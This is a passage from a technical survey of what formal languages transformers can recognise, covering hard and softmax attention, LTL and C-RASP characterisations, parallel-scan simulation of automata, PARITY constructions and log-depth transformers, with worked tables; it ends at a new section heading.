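Yang, Chiang and Angluin (2023, *Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages*) proved that transformers with unique hard attention, strict future masking and no position encodings recognise exactly the star-free languages. When attention scores tie, these transformers attend to the rightmost of the tied positions.

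A formula can be turned into a transformer by giving each subformula its own coordinate, which holds 1 at positions where the subformula is true and 0 elsewhere. The feed-forward network computes the Boolean connectives. For example, it computes $x$ AND $y$ as $\max(0, x+y-1)$.

For $\varphi$ since $\psi$, the head at position $i$ attends to the most recent earlier position where $\psi$ is true or $\varphi$ is false, and copies the value of $\psi$ from there. Going back from $i$, this is the first position that can settle the question. If $\psi$ is true there, then $\varphi$ has been true ever since. If $\psi$ is false there, then so is $\varphi$, and no earlier $\psi$ can count. If there is no such position, the result is 0. Here is the formula ($a$ since #) on the string #aaba:

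| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | # | a | a | b | a |
| Attends to | none | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Result | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The other direction depends on the vectors taking only finitely many values. Before the first layer there are $|\Sigma|$ possible vectors, one per symbol. Each layer then combines a position's vector with at most one other, so after $k$ layers there are at most $(|\Sigma|+1)^{2^k}-1$. With two symbols and three layers that is 6,560, however long the string. (In the AC0 proof the number grew with $n$, because every position could have its own encoding.)

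It is therefore possible to write, for each layer and each vector $v$, a formula $\varphi_v$ that is true exactly where that layer outputs $v$. Suppose these formulas exist for one layer, and take a position whose vector is $u$. Any vector $w$ has a fixed score $s$ against $u$. The next layer's head copies $w$ to this position exactly when

$$\varphi_u \;\wedge\; \neg\mathbf{P}\,\varphi_{>s} \;\wedge\; \big(\neg\varphi_{=s} \text{ since } \varphi_w\big)$$

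is true, where $\varphi_{>s}$ and $\varphi_{=s}$ describe positions whose vectors score more than $s$ or exactly $s$ against $u$. In words, no earlier position has a higher score, and the most recent position with score $s$ holds $w$. The new vector depends only on $u$ and $w$, so combining these formulas with OR gives the formulas for the next layer.

Yang and colleagues also showed that the number of layers corresponds to how deeply the "since" operators are nested, provided that a layer may have several heads. Logicians already knew that deeper nesting defines more languages, so for every $k$ there is a language that $k+1$ layers can recognise but $k$ layers cannot. One such language contains the strings of a's, b's and c's that have $k+1$ consecutive a's after all c's are deleted.

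### Masking and position encodings

The theorem assumes strict masking, where a position cannot attend to itself. Standard transformers use non-strict masking, which weakens hard attention so that it cannot distinguish neighbouring positions with the same symbol. The class then shrinks to the star-free languages in which immediately repeating a symbol never affects membership. This excludes $(ab)^*$, which contains $ab$ but not $aab$.

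Position encodings enlarge the class. If an encoding takes only finitely many values over all positions and lengths, LTL can include a new basic formula for each value, true at the positions with that value. Sines and cosines of the position repeat after a fixed number of steps if their frequencies are rational multiples of a full turn, and a formula can then test the position modulo a fixed number. Yang and colleagues show that masked hard-attention transformers with these encodings recognise exactly the regular languages in AC0, which include $(aa)^*$ but not PARITY. The original transformer's frequencies were not rational in this sense, so the result does not quite cover it.

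Other encodings with finitely many values allow some non-regular languages to be recognised. For example, an encoding that marks the middle position is enough for the strings $\#a^m\#b^m\#$. No encoding with finitely many values is enough for palindromes, although they are in AC0. For each length, the encodings are fixed labels on the positions, so the formula is equivalent to a DFA that reads the labelled string and has the same number of states for every length. To recognise palindromes, this DFA would have to be in a different state after each of the $2^{n/2}$ possible first halves. The two-layer transformer of Hao and colleagues recognises palindromes because its encodings take more values as strings get longer, which lets each position attend to its mirror image.

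Positional encodings with finitely many values cannot replace the mask either. On long enough strings, two positions must share an encoding, and a transformer without masking gives the same output when the symbols at those positions are swapped. It therefore cannot recognise even $a^*b^*$.

### Leftmost and rightmost ties

Jerad, Svete and colleagues (2025) proved in *Unique Hard Attention* that, with future masking and no position encodings, transformers that always break attention ties to the left recognise a strictly smaller class of languages than those that always break them to the right.

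Rightmost attention can imitate leftmost attention in two steps. It first marks every position that has a match before it, then attends to the only unmarked match, which is the leftmost one. Leftmost attention cannot imitate rightmost attention. When all scores are equal, a rightmost head attends to the position just before its own, while a leftmost head always attends to position 1.

Jerad and colleagues show that leftmost attention corresponds exactly to LTL with $\mathbf{P}$ as its only temporal operator. These are the languages recognised by *partially ordered* DFAs, which never return to a state once they have left it. This is because a leftmost head with a fixed query moves, as the string grows, only when a new position beats the best score so far, whereas a rightmost head also moves on ties. There are finitely many possible scores, so the leftmost head moves a bounded number of times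 and never goes back.

The DFA for $(ab)^*$ returns to its start state after every $ab$, so transformers with leftmost attention cannot recognise this language. These transformers can check how a string begins, or whether $a$, $b$ and $c$ occur in that order with anything in between.

### Softmax at fixed precision

Li, Liu and colleagues placed fixed-precision softmax transformers inside AC0. Li and Cotterell (2025), in *Characterizing the Expressivity of Transformer Language Models*, showed that with strict future masking and no position encodings, these transformers recognise exactly the languages definable in LTL with only $\mathbf{P}$, the same class as before. Average hard attention at fixed precision also gives this class. Three idealisations that differ considerably at higher precision are therefore equally expressive here. Rightmost hard attention is more expressive than all three,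 although it cannot count.

The upper bound holds because softmax weights add up to 1, so at fixed precision only a bounded number of them can be nonzero after rounding.

That same rounding makes the lower bound awkward. The obvious way to compute $\mathbf{P}\psi$ is to spread attention evenly over all earlier positions where $\psi$ is true, but if there are too many of them, every weight vanishes. Li and Cotterell repair this with a second layer. They mark the positions where $\psi$ is true and the first head also found an earlier $\psi$. There are few enough marks for a second head to detect them reliably. The extreme case, in which attention can cover only one position, looks like this:

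| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\psi$ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| First head | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Mark: $\psi$ AND first head | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Second head, looking for marks | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| First head OR second head | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first head fails at positions 4 and 5, where there are two earlier matches, and the second head covers exactly those positions.

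The class of languages a transformer recognises depends on the position where its answer is read. Li and Cotterell read it at an end marker after the string, and there the transformer cannot tell whether the last symbol is an a. Telling this is trivial if the answer is read at the last symbol itself, as in the theorem of Yang and colleagues.

They trained transformers on strings of up to 40 symbols and tested them on lengths from 41 to 500. At least one of 15 runs reached 100% on each of the five languages inside the class, but no run did so on any of the seven outside it. The best run scored 87.7% on $(ab)^*$, 64.8% on strings ending in a particular symbol, and 52.1% on PARITY, while an LSTM reached 100% on every language. These results closely match the theory, but rounding cannot explain the match, because the networks used 32-bit numbers, and at 500 symbols attention could still cover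 every position without any weight rounding to zero.

Softmax can approximate rightmost attention if precision grows and the scores may depend on position. *Simulating Hard Attention Using Soft Attention (2024)* gives a method for cases where any two unequal scores differ by at least 1. The method adds $j/2n$ to the score of each position $j$, then multiplies the result by $2\gamma n$. The output differs from that of rightmost attention by at most $4e^{-\gamma}$ times the largest value, or about 0.0002 times that value for $\gamma = 10$. Jerad and colleagues suggest that position encodings that favour recent tokens may work well in practice partly because they approximate rightmost tie-breaking.

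### Local attention

Many language models restrict some heads to a window of recent positions, mainly to save computation. This often improves the model, although one would expect it to reduce expressive power. Li and Cotterell (2026), in *Characterizing the Expressivity of Local Attention in Transformers*, offer an explanation. At fixed precision, a head that attends only to the previous position computes $\mathbf{Y}$, which global softmax attention cannot do. Adding such heads to global ones gives LTL with both $\mathbf{P}$ and $\mathbf{Y}$, a strictly larger class than global heads alone give.

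This class contains $(ab)^*$, but not $(a(ab)^*b)^*$, the language of balanced brackets nested at most two deep, with $a$ as the opening bracket. In that language's DFA, reading $ab$ at depth 0 or depth 1 returns the machine to the depth where it started. After a long run of $ab$'s, the recent symbols therefore do not show which of the two depths the machine is at. Earlier symbols do not help either, because the machine can move between the two depths any number of times.

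Local heads cannot replace global ones. With local heads alone, the answer depends on a bounded number of symbols at the end of the string, so the transformer cannot check whether the string began with an a. A head that looks at the last $k$ positions can detect that $\psi$ was true at one of them, but not which one. Li and Cotterell prove that windows larger than one define fewer languages than a window of one, unless position encodings compensate. In their experiments, a window of one also performed best on both formal languages and WikiText-2, a collection of English text.

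All the classes so far assume strict future masking:

| Attention | Position encodings | Temporal operators | Can recognise | Cannot recognise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| local softmax only, fixed precision | none | $\mathbf{Y}$ | strings ending in a | strings starting with a |
| leftmost hard, or global softmax at fixed precision | none | $\mathbf{P}$ | strings starting with a | $(ab)^*$ |
| local and global softmax, fixed precision | none | $\mathbf{P}$, $\mathbf{Y}$ | $(ab)^*$ | brackets up to depth 2 |
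| rightmost hard | none | since | brackets up to depth 2 | $(aa)^*$ |
| rightmost hard | sines with rational frequencies | since, position modulo $m$ | $(aa)^*$ | PARITY |
| rightmost hard | any with finitely many values | since, any property of positions | $\#a^m\#b^m\#$ | palindromes |

### C-RASP: a language for counting

None of these classes contains MAJORITY, which a single softmax head recognises if its numbers are precise enough. Yang and Chiang (2024), in *Counting Like Transformers*, introduced a small programming language, C-RASP, that captures this ability. A C-RASP program is a list of lines, and each line computes a truth value or a whole number at every position $i$. A line may:

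- test which symbol is at position $i$, or combine earlier truth values with AND, OR and NOT;
- count the positions up to $i$ where an earlier line is true, written $\#[j \le i]\,P(j)$;
- add or subtract counts and constants, or choose between two counts depending on a truth value;
- compare two counts.

The program accepts if its last line is true at the last position. Dyck-1 takes five lines, shown here with their values on the unbalanced string `())(`:

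| Line | `(` | `)` | `)` | `(` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $A(i) = \#[j \le i]\;\text{open}(j)$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| $B(i) = \#[j \le i]\;\text{close}(j)$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| $V(i) = \big(A(i) < B(i)\big)$ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| $W(i) = \#[j \le i]\;V(j)$ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| $D(i) = \big(W(i) = 0\big) \wedge \big(A(i) = B(i)\big)$ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

At the end there are as many closing brackets as opening ones, but $W$ still records that the count went below zero at the third symbol, so the program rejects.

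Yang and Chiang proved that every C-RASP program compiles into a future-masked softmax transformer, given enough precision. Attention returns fractions instead of counts, but all the fractions at position $i$ have denominator $i$, so comparing them gives the same result as comparing the counts.

C-RASP cannot recognise PARITY. On a string of 1s, if a line of the program is eventually always true, its count eventually grows by 1 per symbol, and if the line is eventually always false, its count stops growing. Sums and differences of such counts are linear in the position $i$ from some point on, so the truth value of any comparison between them becomes constant. By induction, every line of the program becomes constant, but the correct answer for PARITY keeps alternating. The same argument shows that C-RASP cannot recognise $(aa)^*$.

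C-RASP can recognise $(ab)^*$ by checking that $\#a - \#b$ is 0 or 1 after every prefix and 0 at the end. So when transformers failed on $(ab)^*$ in Li and Cotterell's experiments, suitable weights probably existed for those lengths but training did not find them.

Yang, Cadilhac and Chiang (2025) showed in *Knee-Deep in C-RASP* that transformers which round to fixed precision everywhere except inside attention recognise exactly the languages of C-RASP programs. The number of layers equals the nesting depth of the counts. The Dyck-1 program has depth 2 because $W$ counts positions using a comparison of other counts.

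They also proved that for every $k$, programs of depth $k+1$ recognise a language that no program of depth $k$ does, so transformers with more layers can recognise more languages. Their examples are strings made of a fixed number of alternating blocks of a's and b's. To check for a block of a's, then b's, then a's, a program can look for a b with an a before it, then for an a with such a b before it. Each further block adds one state to a DFA and at most one nested count to a program, but no fixed program depth is enough for every number of blocks.

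### How small a transformer can be

Two devices that recognise the same language can differ enormously in size. Bergsträßer and colleagues compared transformers with rightmost hard attention to other devices, measuring size by the number of bits needed to write a device down. They found languages for which a transformer is exponentially smaller than any LTL formula or fixed-precision recurrent network, and doubly exponentially smaller than any finite automaton.

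The construction begins with a counter written out in the input. With four bits, the strings look like

$$0000\,x_1\#\;0001\,x_2\#\;0010\,x_3\#\;\cdots\;1111\,x_{16}\#,$$

where each $x_i$ is a letter. To check the counter, each # attends to the previous # and tests that its own number is larger by one. With $N$ bits this takes a transformer of size polynomial in $N$, though the string has $2^N$ blocks.

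Next, many such rows follow one another, and the counter restarts at zero in each. Every block must now also find the block in the same column of the previous row, which attention does directly. The attention score is the number of counter bits on which two blocks agree, so blocks in the same column score highest, and rightmost tie-breaking selects the latest of them.

The transformer can therefore check local rules both along a row and between rows, which is enough to verify the run of a Turing machine. Each row holds the machine's tape, $2^N$ cells long, and the next row holds the tape one step later. Bergsträßer and colleagues choose a machine that uses its tape as a binary counter and goes through all the counter's values before halting. Any accepted string must record the whole run, so it has at least $2^{2^N}$ rows, which is more than $10^{308}$ for $N = 10$.

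The lower bounds on the other devices all follow from the length of this shortest string:

| Equivalent device | Minimum size | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| LTL formula | exponential in $N$ | a satisfiable formula is true of some string at most exponentially longer than itself |
| fixed-precision recurrent network | exponential in $N$ | $D$ numbers of $k$ bits give at most $2^{kD}$ states |
| DFA | doubly exponential in $N$ | if a DFA accepts anything, it accepts a string shorter than its number of states |

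The gaps cannot be much larger than this. Every transformer of this kind has an equivalent LTL formula of at most exponential size, and hence an equivalent automaton of at most doubly exponential size. Every LTL formula also has an equivalent transformer that is only polynomially larger. The best known translation from star-free automata to transformers is exponential, so the automaton may sometimes be smaller than the transformer.

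Compactness makes a transformer hard to verify. Polynomial-time algorithms can decide whether a DFA accepts any string and whether two DFAs recognise the same language. Bergsträßer and colleagues prove that both problems are EXPSPACE-complete for hard-attention transformers, which makes them as hard as any problem solvable with exponential memory. No polynomial-time algorithm can solve them, and the best one can expect is doubly exponential time in the worst case. If attention ties always go to the left, deciding whether a transformer accepts any string becomes somewhat easier and lies in NEXP.

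These are worst-case results about hand-designed weights. Bergsträßer and colleagues say the evidence is mixed on whether training finds such compact solutions. They leave open how succinct fixed-precision softmax transformers are. The construction does not directly apply to those transformers because they cannot find the most recent match.

### A transformer and its DFA

The star-free theorem implies that for every masked hard-attention transformer without position encodings, some DFA recognises the same language. As with bounded contexts, that DFA can be far too large to serve as a description of the transformer.

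Extraction by queries can also fail, for example on the transformer that checks the Turing machine's run with $N = 10$. If L* first proposes the DFA that rejects everything, the only counterexamples are strings with more than $10^{308}$ rows, so the transformer rejects every string that anyone could test, although its language is not empty.

A transformer and a DFA recognise the same language if they accept the same strings, so the transformer need not pass through the DFA's states, even when the DFA is small. For example, a DFA for alternating blocks moves one state forward at each new block, while a C-RASP program for the same language computes its counts at all positions in parallel and never represents a transition.

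Li and Cotterell's 2025 paper tested whether a DFA's states appear inside a trained transformer. They trained small transformers to predict the next symbol in three regular languages, then trained a linear classifier to read the DFA's current state from the network's vectors. For two languages with partially ordered DFAs, the classifier could separate the states. For the third, whose DFA returns to earlier states, the states overlapped, and even a non-linear classifier could not separate them perfectly. That transformer still chose a permissible next symbol up to 98.3% of the time.

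## Running an automaton in parallel

A transformer with few layers can reach the same answer as a DFA by composing the transition functions of the input symbols instead of tracking the state one symbol at a time. Like the NC1 circuit for a regular language, it can combine the functions of neighbouring symbols in pairs, without knowing which state the DFA was in when it reached them, and finish in about $\log_2 n$ rounds.

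For PARITY, the symbol 0 leaves both states unchanged (written $I$) and the symbol 1 swaps them (written $S$). The string 1011 becomes $S, I, S, S$. Combining neighbours gives $SI = S$ and $SS = I$ in the first round, and combining those results gives $SI = S$ in the second. This swap takes the starting state "even" to "odd", so the string belongs to the language.

A small change gives the state after every symbol, not just the last. In round $k$, each position combines its function with the one stored $2^{k-1}$ places to its left, if there is one:

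| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| At the start | $S$ | $I$ | $S$ | $S$ |
| After round 1 (one place back) | $S$ | $S$ | $S$ | $I$ |
| After round 2 (two places back) | $S$ | $S$ | $I$ | $S$ |
| State | odd | odd | even | odd |

Computer scientists call this a parallel scan. *Unifying Optimization and Dynamics to Parallelize Sequential Computation* (2026) explains that it works for any associative operation whose outputs can also be its inputs, including addition and matrix multiplication. *Log-Depth Recurrent Language Modeling* (2026) builds a language model on a version of the scan that needs only a linear number of operations, but replaces composition with a learned network that need not be associative. The output then depends on how the scan groups the symbols, so it need not match the output of any left-to-right reading.

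### One layer per round

In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) implemented the scan in a transformer. Their task, which they call simulation, is stricter than recognition because the transformer must output the DFA's state after every symbol. In layer $k$, a head at position $i$ attends to position $i - 2^{k-1}$ and copies the function stored there, and the feed-forward network composes it with the function stored at position $i$. A function on $m$ states can be stored as a list of $m$ states, so the vectors need $O(m)$ entries, and the feed-forward network needs width $O(m^2)$.

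Every DFA therefore has a transformer of depth $O(\log n)$ that simulates it on strings of length $n$. Before the last round, the vector at a position far into the string holds the combined effect of only the most recent symbols up to that point, not the DFA's current state.

### Resets and counters

When the DFA's monoid is solvable, a constant number of layers is enough. The proof by Liu and colleagues uses a 1965 theorem of Krohn and Rhodes that every finite automaton can be broken into resets and simple groups. A reset is a memory cell that some symbols overwrite and all others leave alone. A simple group is one that cannot be broken into smaller groups. The parts form a cascade, in which each part reads only the input symbol and the states of the parts before it. For a solvable monoid, the only groups required are counters modulo a prime.

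Take a DFA that tracks the parity of the 1s since the last #. It has two states. The symbol 1 swaps them, 0 leaves them alone, and # sends both to "even". This DFA splits into a counter and a reset. The counter ignores # and keeps the parity of all the 1s so far. The reset starts at 0 and, at each #, stores the counter's current value. The exclusive or of the two gives the DFA's state, with 1 for "odd":

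| Symbol | 1 | # | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Reset | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| DFA's state | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A transformer can compute each part in one layer. For the counter, a head attends equally to all positions so far, which gives the number of 1s as a fraction of those positions, and the feed-forward network looks up whether that number is odd. For the reset, a head attends to the most recent # and copies the counter's value from there. The number of layers depends on the length of the cascade, not the length of the string.

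Neither averaging nor copying can handle the part of the S5 word problem that comes from A5, the simple group of the 60 even permutations of five objects. A product in A5 depends on the order of the symbols, which averaging discards, and copying from a single position leaves out the rest of the string. Barrington's theorem implies that no other method with constant depth, polynomial width and log precision will work either, unless TC0 = NC1. A DFA with a non-solvable monoid can have just five states, fewer than the minimum of 60 that Liu and colleagues give. An example is the DFA that follows a single cup in the shell game, whose monoid is S5.

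The bounds grow very differently with the number of states $m$:

| | Every DFA | Solvable monoid | Walk between two walls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | $O(\log n)$ | $O(m^2 \log m)$ | 2 |
| Entries per vector | $O(m)$ | $2^{O(m \log m)}$ | $O(1)$ |
| Attention width | $O(m)$ | $2^{O(m \log m)}$ | $O(m)$ |
| Feed-forward width | $O(m^2)$ | $m^{O(2^m)} + 2^{O(m\log m)}\cdot n$ | $O(n)$ |

For an automaton with five states, and with the hidden constants set to 1, the constant-depth bound allows about 58 layers and a feed-forward width of more than $5^{32}$, or about $10^{22}$. The logarithmic bound reaches 58 layers only when the string has $2^{58}$ symbols. The constant-depth theorem therefore matters for classifying automata, but for an arbitrary solvable DFA the scan gives a smaller transformer.

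Particular automata can do much better, as the last column of the table shows. Its DFA follows a walker on a line of $m$ cells who moves left or right and stays put when a wall is in the way. One layer adds up all the moves. The next finds the last time the walker was at a wall, and only the moves since then matter. (The two-layer version needs an extra operation that takes a maximum.)

The factor of $n$ in the solvable case comes from the counter's lookup table, which needs an entry for every possible count. Liu and colleagues build such tables from four ReLU units per entry, so counts from 0 to 100 take 404 units. The factor would disappear if the feed-forward network could use a periodic function such as the sine.

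### PARITY with fixed weights

With a table that grows with $n$, one layer is enough for PARITY, but each maximum length then needs its own network. Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, gave a two-layer softmax transformer whose weights are the same at every length. A marker stands at position 0, $n$ is the number of positions including the marker, and $k$ is the number of 1s. Each position $i$ has the encodings $i/n$ and $(-1)^i$. The network then works as follows:

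1. A head with equal weights gives every position the fractions $k/n$ and $1/n$. The second is available because there is exactly one marker.
2. The feed-forward network computes
$$\frac1n\Big(\max(0,k-i+1) - 2\max(0,k-i) + \max(0,k-i-1)\Big),$$
which is $1/n$ at position $k$ and 0 everywhere else. This places a mark at position $k$.
3. In the second layer, two heads at the marker read the mark. One favours odd positions by a factor of $e^{2c}$, for some constant $c>0$, and the other favours even positions by the same factor. The network subtracts the second result from the first and accepts if the difference is positive.

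The network therefore uses $k$ as a position and looks up the parity of that position in the position encoding, without ever dividing $k$ by 2. For 1011, $n = 5$ and $k = 3$, so the mark is at position 3. With $c = 1$, the two heads give this position weights of 0.416 and 0.041. The difference, multiplied by the mark's value of $1/5$, is about 0.075, and the network accepts with probability 0.519.

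For even $n$ the final value is

$$s = (-1)^{k+1}\,\frac{2\tanh c}{n^2},$$

so the decision is always correct but the margin shrinks quickly. At $n = 1{,}000$ and $c = 1$, $s$ is about 0.0000015 away from zero. This agrees with Hahn's result for softmax attention.

Chiang and Cholak do not state how much precision the construction needs, but it uses the exact fraction $k/n$, so the number of bits must grow in proportion to $\log n$. Storing the output probability as a number near one half takes roughly twice as many bits as storing $k/n$, because the probability's distance from one half shrinks like $1/n^2$.

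Chiang and Cholak implemented the network, and it made no errors on strings of up to 1,000 symbols. Layer normalisation can also make its predictions confident at every length by rescaling the final value to a fixed size, but this works only without the small constant that real implementations add to the variance.

They could not get a transformer to learn PARITY, even with the same number of layers and heads and the same position encodings as the construction. When they varied the one weight that computes $k/n$, the error oscillated rapidly around the correct setting, because a small change in that weight can flip the answer. If the weight is 1% too large and the string has 100 ones, for example, the mark lands at position 101 instead of 100. Gradient descent is unlikely to find the right value when the error oscillates this way.

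The encoding $i/n$ is another weak point, since it changes at every position whenever the string gets longer. Conventions in the field allow this. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025), for example, lets position encodings and precision depend on $n$ if the dependence is easy to compute. *A completely uniform transformer for parity* (2025) removes the dependence on $n$ but adds a third layer. Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga (2026), in *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers*, point out that the three-layer version works only without masking and that its encodings have no known limit on their growth. Their version has four layers and uses ordinary softmax attention. It works with or without future masking, needs no layer normalisation, and has encodings that grow only polynomially with the position.

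Kozachinskiy and colleagues also proved that no one-layer transformer of fixed size can compute PARITY for all input lengths. Their proof uses average sensitivity, the number of bits in a string whose flipping would change the answer, averaged over all strings of length $n$. PARITY has average sensitivity $n$, since every flip changes the answer. In a one-layer transformer, each head returns ratios of linear functions of the input bits, and the rest of the network has a fixed size. The transformer's decision therefore reduces to a fixed combination of polynomial inequalities of bounded degree. By a theorem of Kane, such a function has average sensitivity at most $\sqrt n$, up to logarithmic factors. MAJORITY has average sensitivity of that order and needs only one layer. The theorem does not apply to the one-layer PARITY solution of Liu and colleagues because its feed-forward network grows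 with $n$.

### Which shortcuts training finds

Liu and colleagues trained transformers modelled on GPT-2 to simulate 19 automata. These included counters modulo 2 to 8, several groups of permutations, the walk between walls, and brackets of two kinds nested at most four deep. The networks had from 1 to 16 layers, and the strings were 100 symbols long and freshly sampled, so memorising them was impossible. The correct state at every position served as the training signal. Accuracy here is the share of positions where the network gave the right state:

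| Automaton | Monoid | Fewest layers for 99% in the best of 20 runs | Median accuracy with 12 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| brackets up to depth 4 | aperiodic | 1 | 100% |
| walk on 9 cells | aperiodic | 2 | 100% |
| PARITY | solvable group | 2 | 86.4% |
| quaternion group, 8 elements | solvable group | 6 | 97.8% |
| A5, even permutations of five objects | non-solvable group | 7 | 100% |
| A4, even permutations of four objects | solvable group | 10 | 82.6% |
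| S4, all permutations of four objects | solvable group | 13 | 88.1% |
| S5, all permutations of five objects | non-solvable group | 13 | 91.3% |

Every automaton reached 99% at some depth, but training was unstable, as the median for PARITY shows. An accuracy of 99% per position is also far below what recognition requires, because if the errors were independent, only 37% of strings would have the right state at all 100 positions.

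The boundary between solvable and non-solvable monoids does not appear in these results. A5 took fewer layers than A4, a smaller group contained in it. Liu and colleagues note that the labels for a larger group carry more information, which may make training easier. The strings are also too short to test the difference between the two theorems. A scan of 100 symbols takes seven rounds, so a 16-layer network has enough layers for it even if no constant-depth solution exists.

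In a few cases, Liu and colleagues could see which method a network had learned. In a four-layer network trained on the nine-cell walk, first-layer heads attended evenly to all earlier positions, and last-layer heads concentrated on moments when the walker was at a wall. This is essentially the theoretical construction, although they do not claim that trained networks generally follow their proofs.

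The networks failed outside the training distribution. Liu and colleagues trained them on 40-bit PARITY strings in which 0 and 1 were equally likely. Accuracy dropped on strings of the same length when 1s were rarer or more common, and dropped sharply on longer strings of up to 128 bits. An LSTM stayed at 100% throughout. A network that counts the 1s and then looks up the parity would behave like this, because it has had little or no training on unusual counts. Consistent with this, accuracy was worse for counts that were rare in training. Unfamiliar positions also contributed to the errors on longer strings, since randomly shifting the position numbers during training reduced the errors but did not eliminate them.

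LSTMs also kept their accuracy when the training labels gave only a few of the states in S5 sequences, while the transformer's accuracy fell. A transformer could match the LSTM on longer strings if it wrote out each state before computing the next and favoured recent positions, but it then lost the advantage of computing the states in parallel.

### Weighted automata and trees

A weighted automaton updates a vector by multiplying it by one matrix per symbol. Matrix multiplication is associative, so the scan applies here too. In *Simulating Weighted Automata over Sequences and Trees with Transformers*, Rizvi, Lizaire and colleagues (2024) used the scan to simulate every weighted automaton with $r$ states in $O(\log n)$ layers. Each position must store an $r \times r$ matrix, so the vectors have $O(r^2)$ entries, compared with $O(m)$ for a DFA.

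The exact version uses hard attention and replaces the feed-forward network with a layer that can multiply its inputs. A second version uses softmax and an ordinary feed-forward network of width $O(r^4)$, and it approximates the true values as closely as desired without growing in size. However, exact values may need as many bits as there are input symbols, because the automaton that computes the value of a binary number can double its output at every symbol.

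Rizvi and colleagues extended the result to weighted tree automata, which assign a vector to each leaf of a tree and combine the vectors of two subtrees by a fixed multiplication rule. The transformer reads the tree as a bracketed string, such as `[a[[bb]b]]`. Each opening bracket attends to its left and right subtrees and combines their vectors. In this example, the transformer computes the vector for `[bb]` first, then for `[[bb]b]`, then for the whole tree. The number of layers is the depth of the tree plus one, which is logarithmic for a balanced tree but linear for one that branches only to one side. A completely one-sided tree is equivalent to a string, which the scan could process in logarithmic depth. The paper left open whether some construction achieves logarithmic depth for all trees.

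Rizvi and colleagues trained transformers on ten automata with 6 to 15 states, taken from a public competition. The strings had 64 symbols, so the theory suggests about six layers. The transformers reached the target error on six of the automata, using 2 layers for two of them, 6 for two and 8 for two. On the other four, they did not reach it even with 10 layers. Neither the number of states nor the size of the alphabet explained the differences.

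A test on a two-state automaton that counts 0s gives only weak evidence that the networks composed matrices. At lengths 16, 32 and 64, the error fell with each added layer until the depth was near $\log_2 n$ and then levelled off, which looks closer to the theory. But counting does not require a scan, since one layer of uniform attention gives the fraction of 0s.

### Depth that grows with the logarithm of the length

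The bound that puts transformers in TC0 assumes a fixed number of layers, and Kolaitis and Sengupta keep that assumption throughout their 2026 survey. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) let the number of layers grow in proportion to $\log n$, using looped transformers, which apply the same block of layers repeatedly. Liu and colleagues' transformers also have logarithmic depth, but their weights change with the length of the string, and Merrill and Sabharwal doubted that a standard transformer could implement them.

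For every regular language, there is a transformer that recognises it by applying a block of eight layers $\lceil\log_2 n\rceil$ times to an input of length $n$, followed by nine further layers. A string of 1,024 symbols takes 89 layers. The weights are the same for all lengths. The construction uses average-hard attention and numbers with $O(\log n)$ bits. Most of the block is used to work out which positions take part in each round, which depends on the remainder when the position number is divided by another number. Since the block is the same in every round, it has to compute that remainder itself. The main lemma shows that seven layers can divide small integers.

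Without the loop, each layer can have the relevant number built in, and

$$4\lceil \log_2 n\rceil + 5$$

layers are enough, or 45 for 1,024 symbols. A network with 32 layers could therefore handle any regular language on strings of up to 64 symbols, and one with 80 layers on strings of up to 262,144. (The paper's introduction gives limits of 107 and 440,000, about twice what its own corollary implies.) This partly answers the complaint that asymptotic bounds are silent about practical lengths, because it guarantees a length at which some setting of the weights still works. It does not give a length at which every setting fails.

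Logarithmic depth also lets transformers decide graph connectivity, the question of whether a graph has a path from one given vertex to another. Each round again doubles the distance covered. There is a path of at most $2^{\ell+1}$ edges from $i$ to $j$ exactly when, for some vertex $k$, there are paths of at most $2^\ell$ edges from $i$ to $k$ and from $k$ to $j$. For a graph with $n$ vertices this takes $18 + 2\lceil\log_2 n\rceil$ layers, or 32 for 128 vertices. However, the input needs an extra blank token for every triple $(i,k,j)$, which is about 2.1 million tokens for 128 vertices.

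Log-depth transformers can solve connectivity in directed graphs, which is NL-complete and therefore probably outside NC1. But they remain inside NC, the class of problems that polynomial-size circuits solve in depth polynomial in $\log n$. Unless NC equals P, they cannot solve P-complete problems, such as evaluating an arbitrary Boolean circuit.

Merrill and Sabharwal prove that a fixed-depth transformer stays in TC0 even if the dimension of its vectors, or the number of blank tokens in its input, grows polynomially with $n$. If TC0 differs from NC1, recognising the S5 word problem at fixed depth therefore requires width that grows faster than any polynomial.

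They tested both predictions on products in A5, training ordinary, unlooped transformers on 100 million sequences of up to 1,024 permutations. For each network they recorded $n^*$, the last position at which accuracy was at least 95%, and kept the best run for each size. One series had width 512 and from 6 to 24 layers, and the other had 6 layers and widths from 128 to 1,024. The results fit the lines

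$$\text{depth} = 4.8\log_2 n^* - 15.8, \qquad n^* = 7.2 \log_2(\text{width}) - 41.7.$$

On the fitted lines, going from 6 to 24 layers extends the range from about 23 positions to about 310, while doubling the width adds about 7. A six-layer network would need a width of around $2^{49}$ to reach 310 positions. This is an extrapolation far beyond the four widths tested, but the difference between depth and width is also clear within the measured range.

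Merrill and Sabharwal point out that the measured 4.8 layers per doubling is close to the 4 in their construction. But at 310 positions the construction takes 41 layers, while the trained networks succeeded with 24, so the networks must have used a more compact or less exact method.

The fitted line also depends on the details of the task. It predicts 16 layers for A5 at length 100, but Liu and colleagues reached near-perfect accuracy with only 7. Liu and colleagues' sequences used three permutations, whereas Merrill and Sabharwal drew theirs from the whole group. With three symbols there are only 81 possible blocks of four, so a network could learn the product of each block directly and skip two rounds of the scan.

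## What trained transformers and recurrent networks recognise
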